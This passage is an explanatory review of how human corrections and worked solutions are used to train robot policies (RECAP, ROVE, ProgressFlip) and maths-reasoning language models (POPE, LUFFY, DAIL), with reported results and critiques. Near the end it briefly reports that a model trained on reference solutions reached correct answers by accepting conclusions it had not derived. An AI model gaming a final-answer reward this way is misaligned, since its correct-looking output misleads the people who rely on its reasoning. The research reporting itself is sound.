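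RECAP gives every corrective action the positive label, whatever advantage the value function estimates for it. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they acknowledge that even experts can't guarantee consistent quality and that taking over disrupts the task. In the version presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2026) list the labelling rule among the design choices that may not be optimal.

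Under this rule, poor corrections could influence the policy out of proportion to their number. Operators take over where the robot is failing, so few of the robot's own actions in those situations will be labelled positive. Suppose the data for one such situation contains 50 robot actions, of which 5 are labelled positive, and 45 corrective actions, all labelled positive, of which 20 are hesitant. The hesitant actions are 21% of all the actions but 40% of the positive ones. A policy that always acts on the positive label would therefore hesitate about twice as often as one trained on the same data without labels.

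If a rescued attempt counts as a success, the value function can also give the robot's mistake the kind of false credit that PACT is designed to remove.

Other groups also label corrections positive regardless of their advantage. *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap* (2026) does this for humanoid robots in shops. *Meituan-Robotics-0* (2026) does too, but it labels only the good actions.

### Laundry, boxes and espresso

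Amin and colleagues tested RECAP on a two-armed robot. The table shows the time limit for each task and the attempts they collected for training.

| Task | Time limit | Attempts without help | Attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold T-shirts and shorts | 200 s | 300 per round | none |
| Fold diverse laundry | 500 s | 450 | 287 |
| Make a double espresso | 200 s | 414 | 429 |
| Assemble, label and stack a box | 600 s | 600 per round | 360 per round |

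The diverse laundry included 11 kinds of item, but the researchers measured performance on button-up shirts, one of the hardest. They compared the final policy with the pre-trained models and with a version fine-tuned only on demonstrations of the task.

Compared with that fine-tuned version, practice and corrections more than doubled throughput (successful completions per hour) on diverse laundry and espresso, and roughly halved the failure rate. On T-shirts and shorts, where the success rate was already high, throughput rose by 50% over two rounds. Box assembly got slower after the first round, but throughput doubled in the second. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time on every task except diverse laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours without interruption.

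The researchers compared RECAP with two other ways of improving a policy from the same robot data, using a task with T-shirts and shorts. One was advantage-weighted regression, and the other was a version of PPO, a widely used algorithm that limits how far each update can change the policy. Both had much lower throughput than RECAP and barely improved on the policy trained with demonstrations. Advantage-weighted regression succeeded fairly often but produced slow policies. However, both alternatives started from a model that had not seen advantage labels in pre-training, so part of RECAP's lead may come from its pre-training.

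### Corrections or practice?

The T-shirt task gives the clearest evidence that practice can work without corrections, because the robot improved over two rounds using only its own attempts. Amin and colleagues explain that the robot had become nearly as fast as the operators, which made it hard to correct.

Amin and colleagues also ran the opposite test, training on demonstrations and corrections without the robot's own attempts, and report worse results than with the full method. This result is harder to interpret because it isn't clear which corrections they used. They ran this test on T-shirts and shorts too, and the earlier version of the paper lists no corrections for that task.

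They also taught the robot to fold a T-shirt with its collar facing up, from a starting position that often led to errors. It succeeded 97% of the time after two rounds. The main text describes this as learning without human interventions, but the 2025 appendix lists 658 episodes with corrections for the same test.

No experiment removes corrections from the espresso, diverse laundry or box tasks. Corrected attempts made up 51% of the new episodes for espresso and 39% for diverse laundry, the two tasks with the largest gains, so corrections may have contributed a great deal to those gains. Amin and colleagues say the relative value of corrections and practice depends on the task, and using both generally works best.

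*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) offers better evidence of how much practice can improve a policy. It starts from a policy that has already learned from demonstrations and corrections, and uses no further human actions. Its method copies only successful attempts. When a robot fails, the method takes up to three seconds of images and joint positions from shortly before the end of the attempt and searches for similar moments in successful attempts, often by other robots. It then trains on those moments more often. With 96 robots, success at packaging phones rose from 79.2% to 98.3%, measured over 120 trials on robots that hadn't collected training data.

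### ROVE: corrections can be bad

ROVE keeps RECAP's labels but drops the rule that corrections are always good. It splits a rescued attempt into the robot's own actions, an adaptation stage in which the operator hesitantly adjusts, and a recovery stage. Its rewards resemble RECAP's but add a penalty of −500 at the end of the adaptation stage. ROVE gives the positive label to the 30% of actions with the highest estimated advantage, whoever performed them, so a hesitant correction can get a negative label.

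RECAP's value function estimates the average outcome in the data, so it assigns a low value to a recoverable state if operators often fumbled there. ROVE's value function is deliberately optimistic. Like IQL, it uses expectile regression, here with the expectile set to 0.7, which gives better outcomes more weight than worse ones.

The value function scores states without using the robot's actions, so it can also learn from videos of people doing the task with their own hands. The researchers recorded 180 videos per task, half of them failures. In one example, a value function trained without the videos scored a half-erased whiteboard too highly, and training with them reduced the error.

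Over three rounds, ROVE's success rate rose from 45% to 80% at erasing a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread into a toaster. Each round added only 69 to 104 episodes. The tests were small, with 20 trials for the whiteboard task and 30 for the toaster task.

*ROVE* reports a higher average success rate than RECAP, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of labelling corrections by advantage, because the two methods also trained their value functions differently. The RECAP baseline gave automatic positive labels only to corrections made after the adaptation stage, so it avoided automatically labelling the worst of the hesitation as positive. *ROVE* also used its own implementation of RECAP. *RePO-VLA* (2026), which made a separate comparison with RECAP, notes that the official code was not available.

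Another test changed how ROVE constructs its labels. Looking 50 steps ahead instead of 16 lowered success on the whiteboard from 80% to 65%, and also moving the penalty to the moment of takeover lowered it further to 50%. With 20 trials, the second drop is only three successes, so it is weak evidence that the adaptation stage needs separate treatment.

### ProgressFlip: short, hard stages

Gu and colleagues object that methods such as RECAP judge each moment of an attempt separately, so each stage's share of the training is proportional to how long it lasts. If a robot takes a minute to carry things around and two seconds to grasp a slippery glass, little of the training goes to the grasp, even if grasping causes most of the failures.

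Their remedy uses human takeovers to measure difficulty. For each stage s, they estimate the failure rate d_s as (failures + 1)/(times reached + 2). Counting only attempts that reached the stage keeps late stages from looking easy just because few attempts got that far. Each moment then gets the weight

w = (1 + d_s/d̄) × exp(Δ/τ),

where d̄ is the average failure rate over all moments in the data, Δ is ProgressFlip's progress score and τ, set to 1 in the experiments, controls how much progress matters. The policy learns by weighted behaviour cloning.

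Suppose an easy stage makes up 95% of the data and fails 5% of the time, while a hard stage makes up the other 5% and fails half the time. The average failure rate is 7.25%, so the first factor is about 1.7 for the easy stage and 7.9 for the hard one. If progress scores are similar in both stages, the hard stage's share of training rises from 5% to about 20%.

Gu and colleagues tested this on two real tasks, making a whiskey sour (17 stages) and clearing a table (21 stages), with 30 trials of each policy per task. The three weighted methods in the table used the same progress scores.

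| Training method | Whiskey sour | Clearing a table |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning demonstrations only | 0% | 7% |
| HG-DAgger | 30% | 47% |
| Weighting by progress | 27% | 60% |
| Filtering and weighting by progress | 47% | 67% |
| Weighting by progress and difficulty | 77% | 90% |

Adding difficulty to the progress weights raised average success from 43% to 83%. Keeping the difficulty weights but switching to the best competing progress model had a smaller effect, lowering the average to 62%. Across these tasks and four simulated ones, ProgressFlip averaged 70.8%, compared with 59.2% for that competitor.

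Progress weights alone may have done poorly because they differ too little between good and failing actions. On the whiskey task, steady progress should score about 0.25, while failing behaviour just before takeovers averaged −0.16. The failing actions therefore kept about two-thirds of the weight of good ones, and the policy still learned to copy them. RECAP's labels separate good actions from failing ones more sharply.

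Gu and colleagues also tested a version of RECAP's value function as a failure detector. On real robots, its score dropped before 54.7% of takeovers, far below ProgressFlip's rate and close to the 50% expected by chance. But they trained it only on data from their own tasks, without RECAP's very large pre-training set, and they didn't train a policy with RECAP. Its labels might therefore do better than this result suggests, and might also benefit from difficulty weights.

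For each new task, difficulty weighting requires someone to list the stages and describe how each one ends. An AI agent then writes a script that divides the recordings into these stages. For the whiskey sour task, the script handled all 100 demonstrations but only 34 of the 40 episodes with interventions, and the other six needed manual checking.

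## Worked solutions that guide language models on hard problems: POPE and LUFFY

RECAP and ProgressFlip improve robots that already succeed some of the time. A language model training on difficult maths problems may have no successes to learn from, much like the block-stacking arm before it had demonstrations. A worked solution can help it start learning. POPE shows the model only the opening of the solution, while LUFFY trains it on the whole text.

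### When every answer fails

For a language model, the state is the text so far and an action is the next token, which is a word or part of a word. On maths problems, a program can check the final answer and give a reward of 1 or 0, so nobody has to fit a reward to human comparisons. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common algorithm for this kind of training, has no critic. It samples several answers to the same problem and calculates each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward. (Some versions also divide by the standard deviation.)

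Suppose the model writes eight answers and all of them score 0. The average score is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the problem. If one answer scores 1, the average is 0.125. The correct answer then has an advantage of +0.875 and each wrong one −0.125, so training makes the correct answer more likely. But if the model succeeds only once in 1,000 attempts, a group of eight will contain a correct answer less than 1% of the time.

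In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) report that Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, failed all 32 attempts at more than half the problems in a widely used training set. Some such failures occur only because the answer reaches the length limit. In *MagicBeanStalk* (2026), raising the limit for a larger model from 16,000 to 64,000 tokens cut the share of hard problems from 33.1% to 10.6%. Qu and colleagues therefore chose problems for their own tests that the model had failed 128 times with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

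They found that the usual ways to encourage exploration didn't help. A bonus for randomness made the model's choice of tokens more and more random without making more problems solvable. Adding easy problems to the training set hurt learning on the hard ones. All problems share the same network weights, and those the model can already solve supply most of the learning signal, so training improves them at the expense of the rest, an effect called ray interference. In a test with one hard problem, adding an unrelated easy problem made the hard one much slower to learn.

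### How POPE works

POPE (Privileged On-Policy Exploration) has four steps:

1. Take a known solution to each hard problem and cut it off at several evenly spaced points.
2. Ask the untrained model to continue from each of these openings, and keep the shortest one that leads to a correct answer. If none does, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
3. Build a training set in which half the prompts are the original problems and half are the same problems with the opening added, along with an instruction to study it and continue.
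4. Train on the model's own answers to both kinds of prompt with GRPO.

The opening is only part of the prompt, so the model is never trained to reproduce it. Providing the opening is like having a person make the first ten choices in the 20-choice task, which leaves the model only the last ten to find by chance.

Qu and colleagues argue that this helps even when the opening is missing because the model first learns to finish from a promising intermediate point. It also practises reasoning close to the start of the problem, because it tends to restate and recheck earlier steps as it reasons. Without the opening, it only has to reach a similar point by itself. To test this, they told the model not to repeat or refer to the opening. It got better at the problems with openings but worse at the original ones, as their explanation predicts.

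### What POPE achieved

The table shows success rates in percent for Qwen3-4B-Instruct. The hard problems are the 256 used in training, tested without openings. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions, and their columns show the success rate for a single attempt.

| Training | Hard problems, one attempt | Hard problems, 16 attempts | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 29.1 |
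| GRPO on hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 31.0 |
| POPE on hard problems | 15.5 | 42.5 | 53.1 | 37.8 |
| GRPO with 1,000 easy problems added | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 37.0 |
| POPE with 1,000 easy problems added | 14.0 | 36.4 | 62.0 | 40.5 |
| Imitating full solutions | 2.0 | 12.4 | 33.9 | 24.5 |
| Imitating openings plus the model's own successful endings | 5.1 | 24.5 | 38.1 | 30.1 |

The untrained model solved 7.4% of the hard problems within 16 attempts, and GRPO made progress on them without any help, so they weren't quite impossible. When training used only hard problems, POPE raised the single-attempt success rate by only two points. Its advantage was much larger when easy problems were mixed in, so a good part of its value seems to come from countering ray interference. Imitating full solutions made the model worse at both competitions than it was before training.

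These results are weak evidence about human solutions in particular, because the solutions seem to come from both people and a stronger model. The paper gives one example labelled as human, from a collection called Omni-MATH, and another that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote for a different collection. The example labelled as human isn't very good, because it asserts that smaller cases "will fail due to insufficient numbers" instead of proving that no smaller answer works. Its headings and phrasing also look like a language model's, so a model may have rewritten it. A program that checks only the final answer would not detect either problem.

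An earlier version of the paper, *Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, tested the two sources separately. It used human solutions for 165 Omni-MATH problems and Gemini's for 495 others. With human solutions, POPE did better than the untrained model and ordinary reinforcement learning on the training problems, similar unseen problems and both competitions. Gemini's solutions also helped, but they were for different, generally easier problems, so the results don't show whose solutions were better.

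Training the model to imitate solutions from either people or Gemini worked poorly. Models that copied human solutions largely memorised them, so these models were a bad starting point for reinforcement learning. Imitating the model's own successful reasoning, produced with the help of Gemini's openings, worked better, but the model before this training often did better than all three imitation-trained versions.

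The earlier version also compared openings of different lengths, though its main text does not specify whose solutions they came from. The shortest useful opening worked best. Revealing the first quarter of every solution reduced the number of unsolved problems no faster than ordinary reinforcement learning, perhaps because it made some problems too easy.

### How LUFFY works

*Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduces LUFFY, a method that adds complete outside solutions to the training group. All of these solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model, so the results are not evidence about human data. The researchers discarded solutions that were wrong or longer than 8,192 tokens, which left about 45,000 problems.

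For each problem, the model generates seven solutions and LUFFY adds an eighth from DeepSeek-R1. If the model's seven all fail, the outside solution gets an advantage of +0.875, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. If six of the seven succeed, the average reward rises to 0.875 and the outside solution's advantage falls to 0.125, the same as for the model's own correct solutions. If all seven succeed, every advantage is zero. The outside solution's influence therefore weakens as the model improves, without a schedule or a critic.

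The outside solution also needs an importance weight to correct for having come from a different policy. The standard weight for a token is the model's probability of writing it divided by the author's. DeepSeek-R1's probabilities are awkward to use because the two models divide text into tokens differently, and a human author has no such probabilities. LUFFY sets the author's probability to 1, so the weight is the model's own probability, p.

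This gives little weight to tokens to which the model assigns low probability, which may be the ones it most needs to learn. LUFFY therefore replaces p with p/(p + 0.1), which changes the weight on the token's learning signal from p to 0.1p/(p + 0.1)². The table compares this with plain imitation, which weights all tokens equally.

| Model's probability for the token | Imitation | Unadjusted weight | LUFFY |
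|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.14 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.083 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.010 |

Without the adjustment, a token with a probability of 0.5 counts 50 times as much as one with a probability of 0.01. With it, the first token counts less than twice as much as the second, but tokens with a probability of 0.001 still count for very little.

The adjustment improved results in Yan and colleagues' tests. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in maths, reinforcement learning alone averaged 45.5 on six maths benchmarks. Adding outside solutions without the adjustment gave 44.4. The adjustment raised this to 47.8, and also removing GRPO's usual limit on the size of updates raised it to 50.1. On a harder set of problems, Llama-3.1-8B earned almost no reward with ordinary reinforcement learning, while its rewards rose steadily with LUFFY.

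### A faulty baseline

LUFFY also appeared to beat the simpler approach of imitating the solutions and then using reinforcement learning. But *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (Limozin, Durech and colleagues, 2026) found two bugs in the software used for the imitation baseline. The more serious one discarded most of the data in each update. The table shows average scores on the same six benchmarks, again with Qwen2.5-Math-7B and solutions by DeepSeek-R1.

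| Method | Yan and colleagues | Limozin and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 44.1 | 52.2 |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 48.2 | 57.0 |
| LUFFY | 50.1 | 46.3 |

With the bugs fixed, imitation alone beat LUFFY. Limozin and colleagues ran LUFFY only once, but imitation followed by reinforcement learning also beat LUFFY's originally reported score by 6.9 points. On Llama-3.1-8B, this sequence scored 43.7, compared with 21.5 for the best published method that mixed the two kinds of training. LUFFY still shows that outside solutions can provide a signal when all the model's own attempts fail, but it no longer looks like the best way to use them.

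This seems to contradict the POPE experiments, where imitation did so much damage. One likely reason is the form of the solutions. DeepSeek-R1's contained its long reasoning, while POPE's human and Gemini solutions were finished write-ups. The models differed too. POPE's had already learned a successful way of reasoning that imitation could disrupt. (The more serious bug can also affect the software that Qu and colleagues used for imitation, depending on the settings. It seems less likely to explain why imitation made their model worse than no training at all.)

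### Solutions unlike the model's own writing

Importance weights become unstable when the author and the model write differently. The correct weight for a whole solution is the product of the weights for its tokens. If the model gives each of 500 tokens 0.9 times the author's probability, the product is about 10⁻²³; at 1.1 times, it is about 5 × 10²⁰. Small differences in style can therefore give one solution almost no weight and make another outweigh the rest of the batch.

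LUFFY avoids this by weighting tokens separately, but its theoretical guarantee also depends on how much the weights vary. If the largest weight is 1,000 times the smallest, the guarantee can require 1,000 times as many training steps as with equal weights. Qu and colleagues couldn't get LUFFY to train stably with human solutions on their hard problems. They also explain that large updates towards rare text can make the model's choices more random, if the updates lower the probability of its usual tokens without making the new ones likely enough.

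Imitation can also transfer an author's style without the skill behind it. Yan and colleagues measured how closely each model's wording overlapped with DeepSeek-R1's, on a scale where identical text scores 100. The imitating model scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8, and the model trained with reinforcement learning alone 8.8. In one example, the imitating model kept writing "Wait" and reconsidering, as DeepSeek-R1 does, but made no progress and eventually began repeating fragments of words. That model came from the faulty baseline, so the bugs may have contributed.

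Human solutions are also hard to learn from because people leave out steps that a reader can fill in. Mendes, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Making Expert Reasoning Learnable with Self-Distillation*, argue that copying such solutions teaches a model to skip reasoning it needs. Their method, DAIL, first has the model rewrite each human solution in its own style with the missing steps filled in. For models that reason at length, one copy of the model writes without access to the solution, and a second copy, which is given the solution, replaces any token to which it assigns too low a probability.

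The rewritten solutions can still contain unjustified jumps, because a model that knows the next result may force its reasoning to reach it. DAIL therefore trains the model to resemble a copy that sees the full human solution, and to differ from a copy that sees only the intermediate results and is more prone to such jumps.

Mendes and colleagues tested this on 417 competition problems that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had failed 32 times, using solutions written by members of an online maths community. DAIL raised the chance of finding a correct answer within many attempts on three sets of benchmarks, including problems harder than those in training, while reinforcement learning on the same problems lowered it. Mendes and colleagues also trained larger models on 669 olympiad proofs by a coach of the US team, which ordinary reinforcement learning can't use because a proof has no final answer for a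 program to check. These results are stronger evidence than POPE's that human solutions can teach a model directly, if the model first translates them into its own way of reasoning.

### Correct solutions that don't help

Work from autumn 2026 focuses less on whether a solution is correct than on whether the model can learn from it. *PIVOT* (2026) reports that POPE gained little even when a stronger model supplied better openings. *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL* (2026) questions POPE's rule of choosing an opening by whether it leads to success, and instead trains a selector to decide how much to reveal. Demo-SCORE dealt with a similar problem in robotics, where a grip that always worked for a person could be a poor example for the robot.

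Other methods change the outside solution or limit its influence. *When All Rollouts Fail* (2026) uses an expert solution to guide the model's choice of tokens, so that the answer is correct but close to what the model would write. *Learning Beyond What You Sample* (2026) lets models learn from one another's answers, but filters out incompatible ones and caps the weight of the rest.

A model can also reach a correct final answer without learning the reasoning behind it. *Learning from Repaired Reasoning* (2026) gave the small model Qwen3-4B reference solutions to 60 competition problems. The model then answered more of the problems correctly, but in some of its correct answers it accepted conclusions from the reference without deriving or checking them. Rewarding the final answer would reinforce this, which is another reason to keep POPE's openings short.

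Flawed solutions can still be useful as hints. *H²R* (2026) tested eight models on problems with two preliminary questions. Imperfect solutions to both questions helped more than a correct answer to either one. They helped less than correct solutions to both, because errors could carry over into the final answer. This suggests that a partly wrong human solution might be worth showing to a model even if it would be bad to imitate. However, the comparison doesn't isolate the kinds of mistakes people make.

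Some of the new work uses no human solutions. In *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026), the model DeepSeek-V3.2 writes the solutions to problems that the learner can't solve. Its instructions are to write like a maths teacher whose student "may miss intermediate steps if you are not explicit".
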